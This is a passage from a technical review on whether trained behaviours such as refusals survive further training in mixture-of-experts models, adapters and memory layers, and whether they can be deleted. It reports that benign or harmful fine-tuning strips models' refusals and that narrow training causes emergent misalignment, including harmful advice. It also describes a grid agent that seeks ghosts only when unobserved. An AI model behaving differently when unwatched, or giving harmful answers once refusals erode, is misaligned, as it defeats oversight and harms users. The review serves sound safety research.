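All four versions learned code equally well, with a perplexity of 2.19. The results only partly fit the prediction. The balancing loss cut the share of nearly idle experts from 29% to 2%, but the model forgot about as much as it did without balancing. The biases evened out the load much more thoroughly. With them, the rise in perplexity was up to 9% larger than without balancing, and the fall on MMLU nearly doubled, from 5 points to 9.

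Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the biases push code onto experts that specialise in the earlier material, and that training then overwrites what those experts had learned. But the damage might be less permanent. The biases suit code by the end of training, and if they stay in place when the model processes older text, they could send that text to the wrong experts. Restoring the old biases before testing would help to distinguish the two explanations. Perplexity rose by about a third even in the version with the most idle experts, so they gave limited protection.

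### Choosing which experts to train

Developers can also decide which experts should learn from which data. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six kinds of task at once: mathematics, code, law, summarisation, translation from Cherokee, and turning requests into structured commands. Training every weight reduced the average score on seven general tests from 62.4 to 55.5. The largest fall, from 42.5 to 30.8, was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those on length and format. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell only from 57.5 to 53.1. Instruction-following resembles a drive more than knowledge does, so behaviours may not last as well as facts.

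Their method, called DES-MoE, begins by measuring how often each subject uses each expert:

A(d, e) = share of subject d's tokens that select expert e

Examples from subject d then train expert e only if A(d, e) is at least 60% of the highest value for that subject. If the most-used expert for law handles half of legal tokens, legal examples train only the experts that handle at least 30% of them. Training updates the shared weights only during the first fifth of the run and stops updating the router after 70% of it. An extra loss term initially keeps routing close to the original, then fades out.

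With DES-MoE, the average general score stayed at 62.4 and IFEval rose slightly to 42.9. The model also averaged 51.6 on the new tasks, compared with 46.6 for the fully trained model. The fully trained model's general score fell from 61.7 after two subjects to 55.5 after six, while DES-MoE's barely changed.

When the researchers removed the restriction on experts, the general score fell to 55.6, about the same as with full training, and the overlap between the experts used for law and for code rose from 0.18 to 0.47. If the rest of the schedule still applied, the shared weights stayed frozen for most of that run, and freezing them did almost nothing to prevent forgetting. Most of the forgetting would then have come from changes to the experts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that shared components are the main problem.

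DES-MoE needs a subject label for every training example. It also protects a behaviour only if that behaviour and the new subjects use different experts. For example, training on code would still update any experts that malware refusals share with ordinary programming.

### Experts added to a dense model

Chen and colleagues studied forgetting in a different kind of sparse model. They froze Qwen3, a dense language model, and added four LoRA experts to each feed-forward layer, with a router that picks one per token. They then trained the model on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks learned one after another. The tasks range from judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts to completing Python code and simplifying German news. Forgetting is

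average over tasks of (score just after learning the task − score after the last task)

The 0.6-billion-parameter version lost 11.2 points by this measure. The average includes the last task, which had no training after it that could cause forgetting, so the average loss on the other seven was about 12.8 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the mixture of features that reaches the router, which arises because attention joins the outputs of several parallel units, called heads, into one vector. They measured how many different combinations of features share an expert with an effective number:

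N = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is the share of an expert's tokens that have a given combination. If four combinations are equally common, N is 4. If one accounts for 90% of the tokens and another for 10%, N is about 1.2. Experts with a higher N on the old tasks tended to have larger increases in loss on those tasks after later training.

This correlation supports their account, but the mechanism is less clear. They found that different combinations produce nearly perpendicular gradients, which should cause almost no first-order interference. Their theorem linking mixing to forgetting avoids this problem by assuming that an update is reasonably likely to damage any combination not well aligned with it. Experts with mixed tokens might also forget more for another reason, such as receiving more varied new data.

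To fix this, they cut the vector into slices and give each slice its own router and experts. In the smaller model, with eight slices and four experts for each, this reduced forgetting from 11.2 to 4.5 points. This design allows 4⁸ = 65,536 routes, so to test whether the number of routes explained the improvement, the researchers also tried a single router that chooses 5 of 26 experts, which allows 65,780. With the same number of parameters, that version lost 9.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from routing the slices separately rather than from having more routes.

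| Method | Points lost, Qwen3-0.6B | Points lost, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 19.0 | 7.3 |
| Four experts, routed by the whole vector | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Separate experts for each slice | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Routing helped, since the model with four experts forgot less than the one with a single shared adapter at both sizes. However, the advantage of separate slices shrank to only 0.4 points in the larger model. A method without experts, which pushes the adapter updates for different tasks into perpendicular directions, did slightly better than the four experts, losing 8.1 points in the small model and 5.4 in the large one.

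These results are weak evidence about models that are sparse from the start. Qwen3's original weights, including its attention, never changed, so everything the model learned and then forgot was in the added experts and their routers. There were only four experts per layer. Updates to attention can't have caused the forgetting, though its outputs may have.

### Training a few entries in a memory layer

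The largest reported reduction in forgetting comes from memory layers. Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 facts from a trivia dataset, one at a time, using a batch of 64 paraphrases for each. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% when they updated only selected memory entries. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the selective method as with the other two.

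The selection uses TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words. For each batch, entry i receives a score:

score = (share of the batch's lookups that retrieve i) × log((B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of background batches, drawn from ordinary pretraining text, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that used entry i. Suppose B is 1,000 and the new batch uses two entries equally often. If 999 background batches used one entry and 9 used the other, the rarer entry scores about 4,600 times higher. Training on the new batch updates the 500 entries with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

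Training every retrieved entry caused more forgetting with no noticeable gain in learning. Choosing entries by how often the batch used them, while ignoring the background text, also increased forgetting, and the difference grew when only 50 entries were trained at a time. Fine-tuning all the memory model's weights made forgetting much worse, so a memory layer alone offered little protection.

Forgetting also depends on the choice of background text. It increased significantly when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions as the background instead of pretraining text, because the scores no longer steered training away from entries that other text uses. This is a problem for drives because ordinary web text contains few refusals. The entries behind a refusal would therefore look rare, and the formula favours rare entries. If a new batch retrieved those entries, they would be among the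 most likely to change. A developer would need background text that includes the situations that trigger the drive.

The optimiser also affects the main comparison, because the 11% figure comes from plain gradient steps, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW. When every method used AdamW, training selected entries still caused less forgetting than the other methods. Switching full fine-tuning to plain gradient steps did not prevent forgetting. At one learning rate, it scored 0.56 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.05, compared with 0.14 in runs that learned almost nothing.

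Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried the method on a model that had no memory layers to begin with. They replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers, which damaged the model, and trained the new layers on general conversations until it recovered. They also tested another way to select entries:

score = p · log(p/q)

where p is an entry's share of lookups in the new batch and q is its share in the background text. Selective training again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The original formula preserved NaturalQuestions scores better when the model learned trivia, but the new one worked better with a different set of facts. Full fine-tuning learned little in these experiments, so it was a weak baseline.

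Facts may also suit this method unusually well. Training 25 to 100 entries was enough for the model to answer correctly in three examples that Lin and colleagues examined closely. A drive that applies across many subjects would probably depend on far more entries, including some that the model uses all the time when processing ordinary text.

### Refusal after fine-tuning

The best evidence about a trained disposition comes from Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They fine-tuned MoE models that normally refuse harmful requests and measured the percentage of such requests that then got an unsafe answer. They also measured how far the routing of those requests had moved, using

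drift = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the original probability of expert i at the last token of the request and qᵢ is its probability after fine-tuning. If two experts go from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the drift is about 0.51.

In one experiment, three models were trained on 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers. Their routing of harmful requests drifted and their share of unsafe answers rose, although much less than when the data included harmful examples. This is a direct test of whether refusal is protected from later training, and it was not fully protected in any of the three models.

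In another experiment, the researchers mixed 500 harmful examples into 5,000 dialogue summaries. This training is partly targeted, because the harmful examples teach the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with SafeMoE, a method that pulls the routing of harmful requests back toward its original state.

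| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |

These models lost most of their refusals without any change to their experts or routers. Kim and colleagues attached LoRA only to the attention layers, and in OLMoE the adapter had about a million weights, or 0.015% of the model. The routes changed because attention sent different vectors to the same routers. This is strong evidence that changes to shared components can disable a behaviour even if every expert is intact. When Kim and colleagues instead trained all of OLMoE's weights, 58% of the answers were unsafe, so training the experts and routers as well did no additional harm.

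It is less certain that the change in routing caused the loss of refusals. Drift and unsafe answers rose together during training, but many other quantities would also have changed steadily. SafeMoE provides better evidence because it intervenes on routing. After each pass through the data, it trains the model on 100 harmful requests to bring their routing probabilities closer to the original ones. With OLMoE, this barely affected performance on the summaries. An alternative defence, adding safe examples to the training data, left 46% of OLMoE's answers unsafe.

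But SafeMoE can't restore routing without changing something else. When only the attention adapters can learn, they have to change the vectors that attention produces so that the routers score them as before, and the experts receive those same vectors. SafeMoE may therefore work by restoring the internal signal that leads to refusal, and the return to the old routes may be a side effect. Forcing the fine-tuned model to use its original experts, as Liang and colleagues did in their safety experiments, would distinguish these explanations. If refusals returned with no further training, the changed routes would be the likely cause of their loss.

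SafeMoE needed little training, which also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed refusal rather than erased it. SafeMoE makes its last correction at the end of the run, so the low percentages in the table measure how well it repairs refusal as well as how well it preserves it. Routing drifted most in the later layers, and correcting only the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as correcting all of them.

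Kim and colleagues tested only MoE models, and dense models can also lose their refusals after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, so the collapse is not evidence that sparse models are more fragile. Researchers could test this by matching a dense and an MoE model as closely as Chu and colleagues did, training both to refuse equally often, and fine-tuning them on the same harmless data. If sparse routing protects refusal, the MoE model should take more training steps than the dense model to lose half of its refusals.

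## Whether adapters protect what the base model has learned

Adapters look like the simplest way to separate old learning from new, because training changes only the added weights. A developer can get the old model back by detaching the adapter, as long as the adapter has stayed separate. This is easy to confuse with keeping the old behaviour while the adapter is attached. Leaving the base weights unchanged does not guarantee that, and the model's behaviour often does change.

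### What a frozen matrix guarantees

Take a layer with a frozen 2-by-2 weight matrix, with a semicolon between its rows:

W = [2 0; 0 1]

A rank-one adapter consists of a column B and a row A. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the adapter has no effect at first, and the first training step can change only B. Suppose A starts at (1, 1), and one step on the input (1, 0) moves B to (0, 0.5). Then

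BA = [0 0; 0.5 0.5]

| Input | Output without the adapter | Output with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Only inputs perpendicular to A, such as (1, −1), keep their old outputs. For every other input, the adapter adds a multiple of B that depends on the input's overlap with A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter leaves a 4,080-dimensional space of inputs unaffected, but a real token vector almost never lies in that space.

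The input (0, 1) has no overlap with the training input (1, 0), so a plain gradient step on W would not have changed its output. The adapter changes it because A reduces both inputs to the same number, 1, before B acts. Higher-rank adapters distort the overlaps between inputs less, but training an adapter with W frozen can still change an output that training W directly would not.

Detaching the adapter restores W exactly. Merging it replaces the stored W with W + BA. A separate adapter slows the model down, which gives developers a reason to merge. In tests in *EpiLoRA* (2026), one rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of Qwen3-8B with 16-bit base weights and 43% with 4-bit ones. A merged model behaves almost as it did before the merge, but the developer needs a saved copy of W to recover the base model, and any later training of the merged matrix changes old and new learning together.

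### How much models forget with an adapter attached

The best-known evidence that adapters limit forgetting comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a dense model, on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of instructions and answers. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science, where a higher score means less forgetting.

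| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA clearly protected the old abilities when the model learned code, but hardly protected them when it learned mathematics. LoRA also tended to learn less. After training on raw code, the best LoRA model solved 22% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26% for full fine-tuning. Weaker learning doesn't fully explain the reduced forgetting, because a rank-256 adapter trained on code instructions matched full fine-tuning on the problems and still forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) also found less forgetting with LoRA in RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, when both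 methods reached the same accuracy.

The results of these comparisons may depend on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for learning. Liu and colleagues tried many rates and saved models throughout training. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Llama-2-7B gave a similar result on mathematics. On this evidence, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can provide much of LoRA's apparent protection. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that lower rates preserved more of the original abilities in four small language models.

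A lower learning rate is not always enough, however. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite photographs, the LoRA version classified 95.2% of them correctly and kept 86.4% of its accuracy on a set of everyday images. The fully fine-tuned version reached 97.2% but kept only 41.2%, and even at the lowest of four learning rates it kept just 55.0%. LoRA therefore often reduces forgetting, but how much depends heavily on the data and the settings. In the comparison with memory layers, a model trained with LoRA still lost 71% of its score on factual questions.

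### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to particular directions in the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple components:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Component i reads the direction vᵢ and writes uᵢ with strength σᵢ. Each component of the fine-tuned matrix writes a direction y of its own. This direction is an intruder dimension if

max over i of cos(y, uᵢ) < ε

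for a chosen threshold ε, such as 0.5. In other words, it resembles none of the original directions. This can happen even when the original directions span the whole space. A direction spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA models had many intruders among the ten strongest components of their matrices, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original components of similar strength made forgetting worse, so smaller weights alone do not explain the benefit.

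The number of intruders grew with the learning rate. At high rates, RoBERTa with a rank-8 adapter forgot more than the fully fine-tuned version, even though the adapter version kept all its original weights frozen. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA forgot the least of six adapter methods in 9 of 12 settings, but the most in one setting where its learning rate was unusually high.

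Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when intruders appear. A weak update only tilts the original components, but a strong one concentrated in a few directions can become a leading component in its own right. They imagine scaling a trained adapter up or down, and calculate the scale at which the first intruder should appear in each matrix:

critical scale = θ / (γ × σ₁(BA))

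Here σ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest component, and γ is a fixed multiplier that LoRA applies to BA. The threshold θ depends only on the strengths of the components in W. The adapter normally runs at a scale of 1, so a critical scale of 0.5 means the adapter is at twice the limit for that matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices tested.

Full fine-tuning spread its update over several hundred directions, and the strongest was typically less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA has to fit its update into far fewer directions, so each must be stronger. Having few trainable weights can therefore make an adapter more disruptive. With rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. In the MoE model OLMoE, with adapters on attention and every expert, 19% of the matrices had intruders,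 so they can appear in sparse models too.

Xie and Alanwar then limited the adapter's strength in each layer to 70% of the threshold. For Mistral, the most fragile model, this cut the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.71 to 1.77, with no loss on mathematics. But a single limit for all layers, set to the same average strength, worked about as well. Halving the learning rate worked better than either limit, with a rise of only 1.12. The layer-by-layer calculation is therefore more useful for detecting that an adapter is too strong than for deciding which layers to restrain.

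### Emergent misalignment from very small adapters

These studies measured general abilities, but adapters can also change a model's dispositions. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model acquires from fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves.

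A rank-one adapter can be enough to make a model produce harmful answers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 weights, and it only adds a multiple of one fixed vector, B, to the layer's output. If later layers already respond to that direction by producing harmful answers, the adapter can trigger that response without containing instructions for harm on every subject.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that after training on insecure code with rank-one adapters, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to 10.4% of prompts unrelated to code. The rate fell to 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3% at ranks 8, 32 and 64, and to about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They also measured movement along a "persona" direction, the difference between the model's average activity on misaligned and aligned answers. Low-rank training moved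 the model toward the misaligned side, and full fine-tuning moved it the opposite way. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing persona that writes insecure code.

This pattern is far from general. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low ranks in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. When they used harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Rank-one misalignment is also not limited to the largest version, since Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in the 14-billion-parameter version by training a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice.

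A small part of the network can also cause much of a broad change in behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained larger adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with its base weights frozen. They then replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the model trained on financial advice, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on medical advice. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that a few heads can influence answers on many subjects.

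Two larger studies from 2026 disagree about how common emergent misalignment is, partly because they used different training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code, using rank-32 adapters. They tested the models with unfinished sentences on subjects including power-seeking and self-preservation, which are closer to drives than most of what forgetting studies measure. Only two models became more misaligned than copies trained on secure code in both runs, and three more did so in one run. The two models affected in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are MoE models, so sparse routing did not prevent the misalignment. Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about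 the task.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets, which covered incorrect advice and other harmful material as well as code. For each of eight harmful behaviours, they measured

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

An increase from 20% to 60% would give a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and six of the eight models had shifts of at least 0.197. Ministral's abilities also declined, which may explain part of its score. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

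Domingues and colleagues suggest that the near-zero result may be due to the model's architecture. Qwen3.8-27B uses standard attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. In the other 48, the adapters were not applied to the part that moves information between tokens. They could test this explanation by adding adapters there as well.

### What becomes of a behaviour stored in an adapter

A model can also learn a behaviour in the adapter rather than the base, such as refusing malware requests. Freezing the adapter and keeping it attached to an unchanged base preserves that behaviour exactly, because the computation stays the same, but it also prevents the model from learning anything else.

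If the developer adds a second adapter for a new task, the layer computes

output = (W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) · x

The first adapter's weights stay the same, but the second can counteract its effect. In the 2-by-2 example, a second adapter with the same A and a B of (0, −0.5) would cancel the first for every input. Nothing in training on recipes favours such a cancellation, but it could weaken the refusals by accident. Training the base model underneath a frozen adapter carries a similar risk, because it changes the adapter's inputs.

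Training the same adapter further puts the behaviour it has learned at more direct risk, because new learning has to use the same few directions. When Chen and colleagues trained models on eight tasks in turn, a single shared adapter forgot more than a set of four routed ones. Targeted training can also seem to reverse a behaviour quickly. Rao and colleagues trained adapters on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples of good advice, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the good advice had removed the behaviour permanently.

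Corrective training can also work when it differs from the original training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned models with adapters trained on one subject and one kind of task, such as medical advice. Training the models further on good examples from a different subject or task usually brought misalignment close to zero. Many kinds of later training may therefore be able to change a drive with broad effects, which is good if the drive is harmful but bad if developers want to keep it.

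Merging preserves a drive only approximately, because rounding to bf16 discards small changes that a separate adapter would keep. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports that this rounding erases most of an adapter's changes to individual weights. These losses can affect behaviour. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used adapters to stop cues in a prompt from changing a model's answers. Only 3 of 51 merged models met the paper's standard for matching their unmerged versions, which included giving the same answer to at least 99% of test prompts. Most differences in the main results were small, but merging noticeably weakened the effect of one training method, probably because its weight changes were small and widely spread.

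Later training can also alter an adapter that has been merged into the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues taught RoBERTa six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter before starting a new one. Earlier skills declined faster than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for a similar model, BERT, which lost 0.6 points on earlier tasks with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. Yet the LoRA version finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites findings that combining several adapters in one model often harms performance more than combining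 fully fine-tuned models does.

Discarding an unmerged adapter removes everything it added, but the base model may still contain much of what produced the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt detected the persona direction in Qwen2.5 before any post-training. When they added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model the direction came from, misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. If an adapter produces a behaviour by strengthening something already in the base, removing the adapter stops the behaviour, but another small adapter could restore it.

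## Whether separated behaviours are easier to remove

Removing an adapter, or any other part of a network, removes a behaviour completely only if the whole behaviour is in that part. A behaviour with its own weights is less exposed to damage from unrelated training, but anyone who has a copy of the model and knows where those weights are can delete the behaviour in one step by setting them to zero. This would be useful for removing a harmful drive, but it could also be used to remove a habit of refusing malware requests.

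A behaviour can also be durable without being easy to remove, or the reverse. An unwanted drive in an idle expert might last a long time, but developers would have to find it before they could delete it. Conversely, a developer might know exactly which weights to delete even though many kinds of training keep changing them. Clean deletion requires a region that holds all of the behaviour and little else, and a network that still works without that region. Ordinary training rarely produces such regions, so several groups have changed the training to create them.

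### One step of gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to decide in advance which weights each type of data can change. The whole network can still help compute the output, but during the backward pass a mask blocks the gradient to some parts, depending on how the developer labelled the example.

Take a layer with two weights, k, which the developer plans to keep, and d, which the developer plans to delete:

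output = (k + d) · x

The weights k and d both start at 0. A labelled example of the unwanted behaviour has an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is −1 for each weight, so an ordinary step would raise both to 0.1. The mask multiplies the gradient for k by zero, so only d rises. If training continues until the error is gone, d reaches 1 and k stays at 0. Setting d to 0 then removes the behaviour. Ordinary training would have ended with both weights at 0.5, so setting d to 0 would have left half of the behaviour.

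For language models, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons before training, use a mask to route updates from unwanted text to them, and delete them afterwards. A few steps of training on wanted text then repair some of the damage from the deletion. The mask restricts only the updates from unwanted text, so ordinary text still updates all the neurons, including the extra ones. The method therefore makes the extra neurons removable but doesn't protect them from changes caused by training on other text.

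### Absorption

Developers can rarely label every example of a behaviour. Suppose labelled examples have raised d to 0.8, and training continues on unlabelled examples of the same kind, which update both weights equally. The remaining error is 0.2, so each weight gains 0.1, and deleting d then leaves an output of 0.1. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled examples, which is called data filtering, the model would have learned the whole behaviour from the unlabelled ones, and there would be no region to delete.

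Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The features that the region learns from labelled examples also reduce the error on related unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal vector. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

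Absorption works only if the region is active on the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design in which each example uses just one expert per layer, chosen by its label. Unlabelled examples of the unwanted material went to the other expert, which learned that material, and deletion failed unless every example had a label. In an ordinary MoE model, absorption would presumably depend on whether the router sent unlabelled examples to the same expert as the labelled ones.

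### The first language-model and reinforcement-learning tests

In the main language-model test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than data filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

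In a larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazard-related biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. The researchers then repaired the model by training it on web text, and retrained it on two of the biology documents. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation reduced the biology figure only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

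The reinforcement-learning test involves something closer to a drive. An agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or to a ghost, which they didn't. The training system could tell diamonds from ghosts only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the agent two experts, and routed labelled diamond episodes to one and labelled ghost episodes to the other. With 5% oversight, the diamond expert alone performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. It surely helped that the two tendencies were easy to name and had little in common beyond walking.

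### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method usually masks the gradients of neurons' activity. This also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers, and some weights that take input from the masked neurons can still change. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets those for the weights that will be kept to zero. It also switches off the removable region during training on some of the wanted data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

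| Training data | Parts active | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Removable region only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the removable region | Kept weights only |

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The removable region consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter discarded biology articles, and the strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but it needed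 about 5% more computation than a normal model to reach the same general performance.

They examined labelling errors in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the material to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text lacked labels, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish was only as good as a normal model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger gradients, relative to weight size, in the removable region than in the rest of the network, as absorption predicts.

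To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to match a normal model's loss on biology, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model that had undergone RMU, a method that disrupts knowledge after training, needed only 50. The 350 steps contained 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as the original training data. Needing this much retraining is much stronger evidence of removal than failing a biology test, although the masked model's slightly weaker general performance may explain some of its slow recovery.

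### When the rest of the network relies on the region

Deleting the region that holds unwanted material can still harm the rest of the model's abilities. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, used gradient masks to confine repeated stories to particular neurons. The model learned general language less well than a normal one because its other neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Deleting the chosen neurons harmed the model further, and this harm was greater the longer the model had been trained.

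They attribute this to co-adaptation. Suppose ordinary text needs an output of 1 and the removable region happens to supply 0.3. The other weights then learn to supply only 0.7, so deleting the region leaves the output 0.3 too low, even though the region was never meant to help with ordinary text. Switching the region off during part of training, as selective gradient masking does, should reduce this dependence.

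The same three researchers then dropped the gradient masks and used insulation itself to separate the material. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), they trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Every layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activates a fixed, random set of 100 neurons from the pool, so any given neuron in the pool is active for about 1.25% of articles.

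Training on a fact found in only one article updates both the shared neurons and that article's own 100 neurons. Updates from millions of other articles interfere with the fact in the shared neurons, but far fewer reach the article's own neurons. The fact persists there, so the error disappears and no longer trains the shared neurons to learn it. Facts that many articles repeat can survive in the shared neurons. In this design, a fact becomes removable because the weights that store it are better insulated from other training.

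A further experiment supports this link. With a smaller pool, articles shared more neurons. The model then remembered less from each article, and slightly more of what it did remember ended up in the shared neurons. Deletion was also hard to reverse. When Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books from another model and retrained it on part of them, it relearned at the same rate as a model that had never seen them. Retraining reversed removal by ordinary fine-tuning within 10 steps.

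But the method is better suited to removing what is specific to one source. A habit such as flattery, which isn't tied to any single source, would count as shared knowledge and be stored in the neurons that can't be deleted.

### Detachable modules and experts

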